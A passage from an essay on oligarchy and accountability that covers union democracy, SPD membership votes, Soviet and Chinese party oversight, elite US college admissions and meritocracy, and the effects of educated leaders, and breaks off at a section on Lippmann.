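Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman looked for an exception to the iron law and found one in the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. As they described in *Union Democracy* (1956), it had had two permanent parties for about half a century. They ran rival candidates for the national offices, and sitting presidents sometimes lost. Lipset and his colleagues named several conditions that made this possible:

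| Condition | How it helped the opposition |
|---|---|
| The local unions were older than the national one and kept much of their independence | Opponents had a base that the national leaders did not control |
| Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs and sports teams | Members heard news from one another as well as from the leaders, and learned to run things |
| Officials did not earn much more than skilled printers | A defeated president could go back to his trade without ruin |
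| Union rules gave out jobs by seniority | Leaders could not punish opponents by taking away their work |
| Members had similar incomes but disagreed about how tough to be with employers | Both parties had lasting support, and neither feared the other too much |

The printers also voted often in referendums, including on their officers' pay. These referendums seem to have worked better than the ones Michels described, because the party out of office had a reason to explain what was wrong with a proposal. Lipset and his colleagues doubted that many other unions could meet all these conditions. Computers later eliminated much of the typesetters' work, and their union merged into a larger one in 1987.

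Online communities are a hard test of the iron law, since anyone can join and hardly anyone gets paid. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, followed 683 wikis, websites that their users write together, as they grew large and complex. They measured whether the wikis kept appointing new administrators, how active existing administrators were on pages about running the site, and how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors. On the whole, the bigger a wiki became, the more control its early administrators had. This is the best evidence that the pattern is common, and salaries or careers cannot explain it. But it does not show that the administrators were serving themselves, since someone has to deal with vandals and contributors who dislike the administrators can easily leave.

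*Breaking the iron law of oligarchy* (Voss and Sherman, 2000) studied American unions that seemed to have reversed their drift into oligarchy. Most union locals, or branches, had stopped recruiting and spent their time handling complaints for existing members. *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (Voss, 2013) explains that Voss and Rachel Sherman interviewed 29 organisers and officials and gathered information on 14 locals in northern California. About a third of these locals had taken up recruiting, public campaigns and protest. Each local that changed had gone through a crisis that brought in new leaders, had hired staff with experience in other social movements, and had help from its national union.

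This is evidence against Michels's claim that organisations inevitably grow more conservative, but much weaker evidence that members can control their leaders. In the changed locals, at least half the staff came from outside the membership, and the national union sometimes took over a local and installed the new leaders. Many ordinary members did not want the change. The leaders were more radical than the members, which Weber had told Michels could happen.

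### The Social Democrats ask their members

The SPD now holds the kind of vote that Michels thought was useless. Since 2013 it has three times asked all its members whether to accept an agreement to govern with its conservative rivals, the CDU/CSU:

| Year | Members | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 475,000 | 78% | 76% |
| 2018 | 464,000 | 78% | 66% |
| 2025 | 358,000 | 56% | 84.6% |

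The SPD's latest membership vote, which ended in April 2025, approved the coalition deal and cleared the way for Friedrich Merz to become chancellor. The result needed a turnout of at least 20 per cent to count, according to stol.it's *Weg für Regierung Merz in Deutschland ist frei*. Only about 47 per cent of all members voted yes, based on the figures in The Local's *Germany's SPD approves coalition deal for Merz government* (2025), because so many did not vote. In 2013 and 2018, more than half of all members voted yes.

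These turnouts are far higher than Michels would have expected, though the form of the vote is much as he described. The leaders negotiated the agreement, which ran to 144 pages in 2025, and the members could only say yes or no. Rejecting it would probably have brought down the leaders and might have forced a new election, so members who disliked it had good reason to vote yes, as the Italian voters had in 1906. The vote may still have affected what the leaders were willing to sign, particularly in 2018, when the party's youth wing campaigned against the agreement and a third of the voters said no.

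Members had more power when they chose between candidates. In 2019 they elected two critics of the coalition, Saskia Esken and Norbert Walter-Borjans, as joint leaders, by 53 per cent to 45 over a team that included Olaf Scholz, the finance minister. Nine months later the party executive still picked Scholz as its candidate for chancellor, and he won in 2021.

In 2025 the SPD lost badly, but its joint leader Lars Klingbeil became vice-chancellor. At the party congress that June he was re-elected with 64.9 per cent, which Frymark (2025), in *Germany*, calls the worst result in the party's history. Delegates could show him that they were unhappy, but he had no opponent they could vote for.

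### A law or a tendency

Whether Michels found a law depends on what he meant by oligarchy. He often wrote as if democracy meant that the members themselves govern, so that any gap between leaders and members was a defeat for democracy. On that definition his law is true of every large organisation, but it means little more than that large organisations have leaders. If an oligarchy is a group that nobody outside it can hold to account, as Bendor and Swistak define it, the claim is much more interesting, but it is not a law, because the printers' union is a counterexample.

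Weber objected to the first meaning as soon as he read the book. According to Drochon, he asked Michels whether the shoemaker who made his boots was his master. The shoemaker knows how to make boots and Weber does not, but Weber decides whether to pay him. Similarly, party leaders need their members' votes and subscriptions. The comparison works only if the customer can go to another shoemaker. The printers had roughly that kind of alternative, but Klingbeil's critics did not.

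The famous slogan is also stronger in English than in the original German, where Michels wrote that whoever says organisation says a *tendency* to oligarchy. The 1915 edition ended with two things that could hold the tendency back, better education and competition between leaders. He dropped competition from the 1925 edition, by which time he supported Mussolini.

"Tendency" is a better word than "law", and unlike the law, the tendency can be tested. It would be wrong if large organisations removed leaders against their will as often as small ones do, or if leaders in office for twenty years lost as often as new ones. Shaw and Hill's results suggest that the tendency holds, at least on wikis. Nobody has counted such removals and defeats across many parties and unions over a long period, and doing so would be a better test than further argument about August 1914.

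## The Soviet Communist Party and the "new class"

The German Social Democrats held their congresses in public, while Russian socialists could go to prison just for meeting. In 1902 Vladimir Lenin, a Russian revolutionary in exile, published a pamphlet on how to build a party under those conditions. His party took power in 1917 and held it until 1991. It claimed the right to rule on the grounds that it understood the workers' interests better than the workers did.

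### Socialism from outside

Lenin argued in *What Is To Be Done?* that workers left to themselves reach only "trade union consciousness", meaning that they learn to form unions, fight their employers and press for better labour laws. He held that educated people had worked out socialist theory from philosophy, history and economics, so it had to reach workers from outside. He backed this with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, the German party's leading theorist. Lenin thought workers could learn the theory, and he wanted the party to support gifted workers so that they could leave the factory and become full-time revolutionaries.

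Lenin's other argument was that the police made party democracy impractical in Russia. He accepted that a democratic party needs publicity and elections to every office. German members could follow a politician's career in the newspapers, so they knew whom to elect. A Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine-tenths of the members, and elections and written accounts would mostly help the police. Lenin therefore wanted a small core of professionals, trained to avoid arrest, with looser trade unions and study circles around it. He also doubted that members could run everything by vote. English unions had once let all their members vote on contributions and benefits, and accepted that they needed insurance experts only after several unions had gone bankrupt.

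Without elections, the professional revolutionaries would have to keep one another honest. Lenin expected them to trust one another completely, and wrote that real revolutionaries "will stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy member. Like Plato's rulers, they would answer only to people who had passed the same tests.

The argument about the police was good, but it stopped applying when the tsar fell. The argument about knowledge still applied and was much harder to test. A union that sets its benefits too high runs out of money within a few years, but a theory of history may take generations to fail. Until then, the party could blame any disagreement on the workers' backwardness. Lenin had already written that anyone who belittled the role of the "conscious element" strengthened bourgeois ideology, whether he meant to or not.

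### Two warnings in 1904

The Russian party split in 1903 into Lenin's Bolsheviks and their opponents, the Mensheviks. The next year Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist active in the German party, attacked Lenin's plan to let the Central Committee appoint and dissolve local committees. She pointed out in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* that the Central Committee could then decide who sat in the party's highest bodies, including those meant to control it. The workers would lose control of the party and come under the control of the Central Committee.

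She also doubted that the leaders knew best. The St Petersburg strikes of 1896, the student demonstrations of 1901 and the Rostov general strike of 1903 had been the movement's great advances, and no central body had planned them. She thought leaders tended to cling to methods that had worked before. But she admitted that her alternative, rule by the majority of politically experienced workers, needed political freedom, which Russia did not have.

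In *Our Political Tasks*, Leon Trotsky (1904), then 24, criticised the party's St Petersburg committee for acting in the workers' place, a habit he called "substitutionism". The committee had helped to get two reactionaries expelled from a congress on technical education without involving any workers. When a propagandist told a workers' circle about it afterwards, one man asked, "But what are we going to do now?" Trotsky wanted the committee to explain such events in advance and collect signatures, so that the demand would come from hundreds or thousands of workers. He warned that, inside the party, the organisation would substitute itself for the party, the Central Committee for the organisation, and finally a dictator for the Central Committee.

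Trotsky joined the Bolsheviks in 1917 and disowned the pamphlet, which Stalin used against him ten years later. His prediction was remarkably accurate, but his remedy was doubtful. The British Marxist Tony Cliff noted in 1960 that Trotsky saw the only safeguard in a broad, democratic party on the Western European model. Soon after the pamphlet appeared, Michels found his iron law of oligarchy in parties of that kind.

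### Recall, for opponents

The Bolsheviks seized power in early November 1917 and let an election for a Constituent Assembly go ahead later that month. They won about a quarter of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a peasant party, won the most seats. Lenin then asked the executive of the soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, to allow the recall of deputies, as the Paris Commune had. In his *Report on the Right of Recall* (1917) he said that the last change of ruling party had taken a stormy revolution, but that with a right of recall "a simple vote would have sufficed". He also had a fair point about this election, because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after the lists of candidates closed, and many peasants had voted for a party that had already split.

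The executive agreed within days. According to an editors' note to Lenin's *Draft Decree On The Right Of Recall*, several peasant and army congresses then recalled deputies, all of them liberals, Mensheviks or Right Socialist Revolutionaries. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks closed the Assembly after one sitting.

Shubin's *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* traces how, in less than a year, the soviets went from independent bodies containing several parties to uniform units of a centralised state. Opposition parties won several local soviet elections in the spring of 1918, and the Bolsheviks dissolved some of the new soviets. Voters kept the legal right to recall a deputy, but they could replace him only with another candidate the party approved.

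### The ban on factions

In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled and demanded free elections to the soviets. While the army was putting them down, the party's Tenth Congress passed a resolution, *On Party Unity* (1921), that ordered every group with its own platform to dissolve at once. Individual members could still criticise the leaders. The Central Committee could expel anyone who broke the rule, but expelling one of its own members required a two-thirds vote at a joint meeting with the Control Commission, the party's disciplinary body. According to the notes to Lenin's speeches at the congress, delegates rejected an amendment that would have had disputed points discussed at general meetings and in the press.

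The party had just come through a civil war, and Trotsky later said that its leaders had meant the ban on factions to be temporary. But members can't replace a leader unless they first agree on a successor, and the ban made that an offence. The American printers' union stayed democratic because it had two permanent parties, an arrangement the Soviet resolution forbade.

Alexander Shliapnikov, a metalworker who wanted the unions to run industry, was the first Central Committee member to face the new penalty. He escaped it by one vote in August 1921, according to a later party resolution, *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition*. Trotsky and Grigory Zinoviev had both supported the ban, but in October 1927 they were expelled from the Central Committee by a decision included in *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*.

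### The inspectors and the General Secretary

In 1920 the Bolsheviks also set up the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, which sent ordinary people into government offices to check officials' work and learn how to govern. Stalin ran it until 1922, when he became the party's General Secretary. By then it had about 12,000 staff, and professional officials did most of its work.

Lenin, who was ill and close to the end of his working life, turned against the Inspectorate. In *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923) he wrote that it had no authority at all and that no institution was worse organised. A companion article set out his plan. He would cut the staff to three or four hundred carefully tested people, merge the Inspectorate with the Control Commission, and add 75 to 100 workers and peasants to the commission. Some of them would attend meetings of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party,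 and read its papers beforehand. Nobody's authority, including the General Secretary's, was to stop them from asking questions. The party newspaper, *Pravda*, left out the words about the General Secretary. Trotsky, who was not a neutral witness, later claimed that most of the Politburo had at first opposed even printing Lenin's proposals.

The congress of April 1923 approved the merger and enlarged the commission to fifty members. Its new head was Valerian Kuibyshev, an ally of Stalin. Four years later the commission helped expel Trotsky and Zinoviev from the Central Committee.

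Lenin thought more about what the inspectors should know, even wanting them to pass examinations in administration, than about who would choose them. The congress elected both the Central Committee and the Control Commission, but Stalin's office appointed the provincial secretaries, who largely decided which delegates came to the congress. Formally, everyone had a reviewer, as in the loop Bendor and Swistak describe, but in practice Stalin chose the people who reviewed him. Nikita Khrushchev, his successor, told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates whom the 1934 congress elected to the Central Committee.

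### Posts on a list

Stalin's control over appointments grew into a system called the *nomenklatura*. Every party committee, from the Central Committee down to the district, kept a list of posts that nobody could fill without its approval. The lists included posts outside the party, such as those of ministers, factory directors, newspaper editors, judges and the chairmen of collective farms, whom the farmers formally elected. Each committee also kept a list of people it thought suitable for promotion.

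The Central Committee's first lists, from 1923, covered about 5,000 posts, and by 1946 the committee controlled about 42,000. Since the lists were secret, outsiders could not count the posts at every level. Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who had moved to the West, estimated in *Nomenklatura* (1980) that about 750,000 people held them, or some three million including their families, a little over one per cent of the population. Senior officials had the use of special shops, clinics and country houses, which they lost if they lost their posts.

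The lists also left few people in a position to expose a bad official. If a factory director hid an accident, the local editor, prosecutor and trade union chairman usually owed their jobs to the same committee as he did. No Soviet radio station would have reported the accident without the party's permission.

### A class or a caste

Milovan Djilas was one of the most powerful men in communist Yugoslavia until 1954, when the party removed him from its leadership for criticising its officials. He was in prison when *The New Class* came out in New York in 1957. The book defines ownership as the right to use, enjoy and dispose of something. Party officials decided what the factories made, what the workers earned and who got the good flats, so Djilas argued that they collectively owned the nationalised economy, whoever held legal title, and were a ruling class. Each official enjoyed this property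 only as a member of the group. Djilas traced the class to Lenin's professional revolutionaries and argued that, unlike earlier classes, which had grown rich before they took power, it took power first and then built the economy it lived on.

Trotsky had rejected this view twenty years earlier. Writing in exile in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937), he accepted that officials controlled the state and lived off it, but pointed out that they held no shares and could not leave their positions to their children. He called them a caste, whose privileges were an abuse of power. The difference mattered to him because a political revolution could remove a caste and leave state property in place. He also predicted that the officials would eventually want to become owners, because privileges lose half their value if they can't be passed on.

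Later critics found other problems with Djilas. His definition seems too wide, since the managers of a Western company also control property that belongs to somebody else. "Ruling class" is also an odd name for people whom Stalin could have shot in such numbers, though officials were much safer after he died. Djilas was also vague about who belonged to the class. In the 1970s two Hungarian dissidents, György Konrád and Iván Szelényi, argued that the educated as a whole were moving towards class power, because a planned economy rewards those who claim to know what society needs. Their argument fits Lenin's pamphlet better than it fits the Soviet Union, where many engineers and professors had little power and less money than a district secretary.

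Trotsky's prediction held up well. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White found in 1996 that about three-quarters of President Boris Yeltsin's senior officials and three-fifths of Russia's business elite had come from the old *nomenklatura*. Officials who already owned the economy would have had less reason to privatise it. But Djilas was right that nationalising property does not give the public control of it, and Trotsky's own account of the officials largely supports this.

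### Mao calls in the crowd

By the mid-1960s Mao Zedong, who had led China's communists to power in 1949, thought that the country's officials were turning into a class opposed to the workers. He did not trust the party's own inspectors to deal with this. In August 1966 the Central Committee approved a plan for new groups whose members the masses would elect, as in the Paris Commune, and could criticise and replace at any time. Students formed bands of Red Guards, covered walls with accusations and paraded officials through the streets. In early 1967 rebels in Shanghai overthrew the city's party committee and proclaimed a commune.

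Mao had the commune renamed within three weeks. He asked what would become of the party if every city set one up, and said there would always have to be some kind of core. Revolutionary committees of army officers, rebels and former officials took over.

The Cultural Revolution targeted people no inspector would have investigated, including Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, who died in custody in 1969. But the crowds had no agreed charges or rules of evidence, and an accused official had no real chance to reply. Students could see that an official had a car and a large house, but they knew little about his work, so they judged him by his family background or by what they guessed Mao wanted. Rival groups of rebels fought over who was loyal. Mao was the one ruler they could not accuse, and he could both start the movement and have the army stop it. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimated from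 local histories that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died, most of them at the hands of soldiers, militia and the new authorities rather than Red Guards.

### The party inspects itself

After Mao's death the party went back to inspectors, setting up the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection in 1978. In 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, added a National Supervisory Commission, which shares offices and staff with the party commission. The new commission covers everyone who exercises public power, including people outside the party, and can hold suspects for months without a lawyer. The constitutional amendment that provided for it also abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which Xi Jinping held.

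*China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (Cao, 2026) reports that the two commissions punished 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 the year before. The 115 senior officials held provincial or ministerial rank or above. China's Communist Party still fills important posts from lists, and its central personnel department manages roughly 3,000 officials, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). If these are more or less all the officials of that rank or above, nearly 4 per cent of them came under investigation in a single year, which is close to the lowest estimate for Athenian generals.

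Most of the people punished were much less important. Dong and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that inspectors punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, of whom 467,000 were villagers, company employees and others below the rank of official. Only about 4 per cent of the cases in which inspectors took any action, even a warning talk, were in the most serious category, which covers suspected crimes.

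The commissions also investigate their own staff. In 2025 they opened cases against 4,119 inspectors, punished 3,763 and referred 234 for possible prosecution (Yang, 2026, *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025*). They had handled about 35,000 reports about inspectors, so roughly one in eight led to a case. In the 2026 figures for officials and citizens in general, more than one lead in three became a case. Inspectors may be going easy on their colleagues. They may also attract more false complaints, because their work makes them enemies, and the two sets of figures may not count reports in the same way.

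The Chinese Communist Party has its own theory of why self-supervision can work. In 1945 a visitor to Mao's headquarters, Huang Yanpei, asked how the communists would escape the cycle in which dynasties rise and decay. Mao answered that they had found the way out in democracy, because a government that the people supervise does not dare to slacken. In 2021 Xi Jinping said that the party had found a second answer, "self-revolution", meaning that it would keep purging itself.

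Some evidence supports Xi. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu (2018) studied the early years of Xi Jinping's campaign and concluded that it was largely a real attempt to remove corrupt officials, and that ties to most other top leaders gave no protection, though ties to Xi himself seemed to. The inspectors look for more than bribes. China Daily reports 141,000 cases in 2025 of "formalism and bureaucratism", the party's terms for going through the motions and ignoring the public.

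However, fear of inspectors can make officials less useful. Erik Wang found in 2022 that local officials proposed fewer development projects after investigations in their area. A commentator quoted by Radio Free Asia (2026) called the latest punishments a mass campaign inside the party. That is a fair description of how the punishments reach officials, though the accusers are now professionals. Ordinary people can still report an official, and sent in more than 800,000 accusations in nine months of 2026. But they have no say in what happens next, and the press cannot pursue a case that the party has dropped.

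The discipline commission works under the Central Committee, which Xi leads, and its head sits with him on the Politburo's Standing Committee. It therefore has the same weakness as the imperial Censorate, whose inspectors could bring down a minister only when the emperor was willing. The most senior official it has caught so far is Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Standing Committee who had run the police and the courts. The investigation became public only in 2014, when he had been retired for more than a year and Xi was in charge. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets.

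## American elite universities and the critique of meritocracy

A year after Djilas's *The New Class* came out, the British sociologist Michael Young (1958) imagined a different new class, one that owed its position to intelligence tests. The narrator of his *The Rise of the Meritocracy* is a smug official in 2033 who looks back on how Britain came to have "rule not so much by the people as by the cleverest people". In his story the state tests every child and sends the clever ones to the best schools, whatever their parents do. Employers choose staff by intelligence and effort, and the stupid sons of rich men fall in status.

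Selection also takes away the workers' leaders. A clever miner's son who would once have run the union now becomes a senior civil servant. The narrator thinks this makes his class safe, because people without clever leaders cannot organise a successful revolt, but a footnote to his last sentence reports that he has died in a revolt. A 2021 review of *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, written days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, points out that Young expected the revolt to come from the left, with women prominent in it, whereas recent movements against experts have mostly come from the right.

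Young had helped to write Labour's 1945 manifesto, and in old age he was annoyed to hear a Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, use "meritocracy" as praise. In *Down with meritocracy*, Young (2001) accepted that it makes sense to give individual jobs to the people who do them best, but he objected to people with one kind of ability becoming a class closed to others. He compared Blair's cabinet with that of 1945, in which the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had left school at eleven and risen through the dockers' union. He thought ordinary people no longer had spokesmen like Bevin.

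If Young was right, selection by ability weakens popular checks by drawing away from the working class the people who would ask officials the questions they prefer to avoid. In the United States, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Congress has always had very few members from working-class jobs, so universities cannot have deprived workers of a strong position there.

### How success buys the next success

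A ruling group chosen for ability can become closed to newcomers without breaking its own rules. Parents who do well in examinations get well-paid jobs and spend the money on good schools, tutors and houses in the right neighbourhoods, and their children then do well in the same examinations. The Venetian nobles, by contrast, had to pass laws to keep newcomers out.

In *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019), Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, considered how much more a rich American family spends on a child's education than a middle-class family does. He estimated that if the rich family invested the difference instead, the child would inherit about ten million dollars by the time the parents died. He also argued that educated people reshape work to suit themselves. For example, banks once employed many loan officers with ordinary educations to judge who could repay a mortgage. Now a small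 number of highly trained financiers package the loans, and clerks fill in forms.

In *Twilight of the Elites* (2012), the journalist Christopher Hayes adapted Michels's phrase to call the process the "iron law of meritocracy". He argued that selection by merit produces inequality, which eventually grows large enough to defeat the selection. His main example was his old school, Hunter College High School in New York, a free public school that admits children on one examination. Families began paying for months of coaching, which undermined the examination's apparent fairness. The share of new pupils who were black or Hispanic fell from 18 per cent in 1995 to 4 per cent in 2009. These figures cover race rather than income, and only one school, so they illustrate Hayes's law but do not prove it.

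### Twelve colleges

Much better evidence comes from the eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Fewer than one in 200 Americans attends any of these twelve, yet they educated a quarter of US senators, more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives, and three-quarters of the justices who joined the Supreme Court in the past half-century. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked the tax records of parents and children to test scores and to admissions files from several selective colleges, covering 2.4 million students.

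Rich children get higher scores on the SAT and ACT, the standard entrance tests, so Chetty and his colleagues compared children with equal scores. Those from the richest 1 per cent of families, with incomes above $611,000, were more than twice as likely to attend one of the twelve colleges as those from families earning $91,000 to $114,000. Two-thirds of this gap came from the colleges' admissions decisions. Among applicants with the same scores, those from the top 1 per cent were 58 per cent more likely to be admitted. Richer students were also somewhat more likely to apply, and to accept a place if offered one.

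Legacy preference, which favours the children of a college's own graduates, accounted for 46 per cent of this advantage. Another 31 per cent came from higher ratings for things like leadership and activities outside class, and 24 per cent from the recruitment of athletes, who tend to come from richer families. Graduates' children had an advantage only at their parents' college, which suggests that they were not simply better candidates in ways that test scores miss. The ratings for activities depended heavily on the applicant's school. Pupils from non-religious private schools got in twice as often as similar pupils from public schools in affluent areas, although admissions officers rated the two groups about equally on academic work. Leading public universities gave the rich no advantage.

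The students whom these colleges admit might have done just as well elsewhere, so Chetty and his colleagues measured the effect of the college itself by comparing applicants admitted from the waiting list with those rejected from it. The applicants a college admitted were no more likely than those it rejected to get into other colleges in the group. This suggests that the choice between them was close to chance, depending on such things as whether the orchestra needed a particular instrument. In the published version, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) estimate that attending one of the twelve instead of an average leading public university raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent. It also nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working for a prestigious firm, but has little effect on average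 earnings.

The preferences that favoured the rich did not predict later success, while test scores and academic ratings did. So the colleges could have been more open and admitted more able students at the same time.

The study tracked earnings and employers, though, and its link to political power is an inference from where senators and judges went to college. The pattern is much weaker below the national level. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America’s Leaders* reports that in 22 states no state supreme court justice had attended any of the twelve as an undergraduate.

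Ending all three preferences would also change less than their critics might hope. Chetty and his colleagues estimate that the share of students from outside the richest 5 per cent of families would rise by 8.8 percentage points if the same people kept applying. City Journal puts the current share from the richest 5 per cent at about 42 per cent, so those families would still fill about a third of the places. Most of their remaining advantage would come from their children's better scores and grades, the kind of inheritance whose monetary value Markovits estimated.

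Since then the colleges have moved faster on tests than on legacies. Most of the twelve stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, and by October 2025 nine of them had restored the requirement or announced that they would. Dartmouth had found that poorer applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them get in. On legacies, California banned preferences for the children of graduates and donors at private colleges from September 2025. The law's only penalty is that the state publishes the names of colleges that break it, which is about as mild as the drum in Huang Zongxi's schools. Stanford announced that it would keep considering family ties for students entering in 2026, and gave up state money for student aid to do so.

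### Whether the winners deserve it

The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that even if colleges removed every unfair advantage, so that talent and effort alone decided who rose, the system would still do harm. Nobody earns the talents they are born with, or the luck of living in a society that pays well for them. But people who win what looks like a fair contest tend to believe that they deserve their position and that the losers deserve theirs. Opening up the colleges could make this problem worse, because a fairer contest makes the belief more convincing.

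Sandel accepted that a surgeon should be chosen for skill, but he worried about what successful people conclude from their success. This matters for accountability because officials who think they have earned the right to rule may also think that a lay judge has no right to question them. It is hard to know how many officials think this way, and Sandel offers more argument than evidence on the point.

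Sandel proposed that colleges such as Harvard and Stanford turn down the applicants who could not do the work and draw lots among the rest, who might number more than twenty thousand. The Athenians and Venetians used lotteries to prevent bribery, whereas Sandel wanted one to remind the winners that they had been lucky. A lottery would make expensive coaching less useful, since applicants would gain nothing by being far above the qualifying standard. It would also ignore information, because higher scores predict later success.

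Adrian Wooldridge, a journalist at *The Economist*, defended selection by merit in *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021). He argued that before it, men mostly inherited offices, bought them or got them from friends. In his view money has corrupted selection, and the remedy is more merit. He would end preferences for graduates' children, test more widely, and give clever poor children places in selective schools. He argued that closing most of Britain's grammar schools, which chose pupils by examination at eleven, took away one of these children's few chances to advance.

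Chetty's study supports Wooldridge on legacies. It also estimates that the twelve colleges could admit many more poor students by giving poor applicants with high academic ratings a smaller boost than graduates' children get now. It estimates that more of the colleges' students would then reach the top. Hayes's objection still applies, because rich parents will pay for coaching in whatever the new test measures. Young's complaint grows stronger the better Wooldridge's remedy works, since a more efficient search for talent would find more of the people who might have led the unions.

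### Whether educated rulers govern better

Most voters seem to agree that education helps. In *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol used data on more than 1,400 world leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20 per cent more likely than autocracies to choose highly educated ones. But it is difficult to find out whether such leaders do a better job, because prosperous, well-run countries may be more likely to choose them.

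Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken got round this in 2005 by studying leaders who died in office. The timing of a heart attack doesn't depend on the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably has something to do with the change of leader. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they had enough economic data for 57 deaths, and growth shifted far more after them than it normally does. Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, added leaders who left because of terminal illness and looked at their schooling. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate degree and by only 0.05 points after the loss of one without, according to figures quoted in the blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011).

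Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reanalysed the same data in 2016 with a wider set of outcomes and found no advantage for educated leaders. They found none in close elections to the US Congress or for Brazilian mayors either. Close elections are useful because a town where a graduate won by a few votes is probably much like a town where one lost by a few, apart from who became mayor. *How Do the Educated Govern?* (2023) used the same method to study Spanish towns between 2003 and 2011. Towns whose mayors had degrees did no better on unemployment, deficits or keeping to their budgets, and spent less on capital projects such as basic infrastructure. In *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (2024), Bastos and Sánchez compared Brazilian towns in the same way for 2000 to 2008, and estimate that highly educated mayors were worse for local growth and children's health.

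These results disagree partly because the two methods measure different things. Suppose voters give each candidate up to ten points for ability and add two for a degree. In a tied race, a graduate with five points for ability faces a non-graduate with seven. If a degree makes a mayor two points better, the two will govern equally well, and a study of close elections will find that education makes no difference. If voters overrate degrees, the graduate will do worse, which is one possible explanation for the Brazilian result. Party loyalty decides many elections, so the effect in real towns is probably smaller than in this example, but it pushes every study of close elections in the same direction.

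The studies of deaths have the opposite problem. They compare a leader with whoever came next, and a president with a doctorate may differ from his successor in party, background and ability as well as schooling. There are also few deaths to study, so a handful of unusual countries can move the average. Growth is a noisy measure of a leader, and Easterly and Pennings found that many of the leaders with statistically significant effects on it were surprises. Prime ministers can also do more about growth than mayors can, so both sets of results could be right for the offices studied.

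The Spanish mayors may also have wanted different things. People with degrees earn more, lose their jobs less often and rely less on public services, so they have less reason to spend on those services.

A degree is a poor measure of ability, and Sweden has better ones. For decades its army tested the reasoning of about nine in ten young men, usually at 18. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored well enough, to judge their capacity to lead. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these scores to the records of everyone who stood for parliament or a town council between 1982 and 2010. Years of schooling had a correlation of 0.51 with the reasoning score and 0.30 with the leadership score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A study that treats graduates as the able ones will therefore misclassify many people.

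Swedish politicians were abler than the people they represented, and the gap widened at each step from candidate to councillor to mayor. The average mayor scored higher on reasoning than about three-quarters of Swedish men. Politicians also scored well above their own siblings, so family background cannot explain most of the difference. Yet councillors' fathers had almost exactly the same spread of incomes as everybody else's, and the spread was only a little less even for mayors and members of parliament. Doctors and the heads of large companies had much richer fathers.

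This shows that choosing able rulers need not mean choosing the children of the rich. It does not prove that able politicians governed better, and women and immigrants were still scarce among them. Swedish universities admit students on school grades and charge no fees, which probably helps, as does the way people enter politics. Most councillors keep their ordinary jobs, and parties watch members argue and organise for years before moving the better ones up the list of candidates. Academics scored higher than the mayors on reasoning but had some of the lowest scores for leadership, a weakness an entrance examination would not have revealed.

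## Lippmann and Dewey on whether the public can oversee experts

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in two books of the 1920s that understanding a public problem depends more on a person's position than on their ability. He thought officials understand a problem because they work on it every day, while everybody else sees it from outside, however clever they are. An engineer who knows all about railways is an outsider on farm tariffs. Lippmann therefore asked how outsiders could check insiders without first learning what insiders know.

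### Pictures of a world out of sight

Lippmann (1922), in *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of *Public Opinion*, described an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. The mail steamer came every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the islanders, who had gone on treating one another as friends, learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. Lippmann thought most people are in this position most of the time, because they act on a picture of the world but the consequences follow in the real one. For example, an American who has never seen the front cannot imagine three million soldiers, so she imagines the French commander and the Kaiser fighting a duel.

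Lippmann thought newspapers could not correct all these pictures, because they can normally report only what some institution has already recorded. To improve the records, he proposed giving each of the ten departments in the US cabinet a bureau of experts with the right to see any paper and question any official. The experts would serve for life unless a trial by professional colleagues removed them, and neither the department nor a hostile Congress could quietly cut off their funding. They would report facts and leave decisions to others, since an expert who wants a particular policy starts to see what he wishes to see. Lippmann expected experts to be tempted to pass on only the facts that suited them, so he wanted to separate the people who investigate from the people who act.

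Lippmann gave the example of infant mortality. He wrote that when officials publish comparable figures for different places, the death rate often falls, because the city council notices babies it had overlooked, as if they had elected a member. But officials and legislators would be the main readers of the bureaus' reports, and ordinary citizens would not have to study them.

A government can still fire an expert whose facts it dislikes. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The life tenure Lippmann proposed would have protected her, but it would also have protected a careless statistician whose colleagues were loyal.

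### Signs an outsider can read

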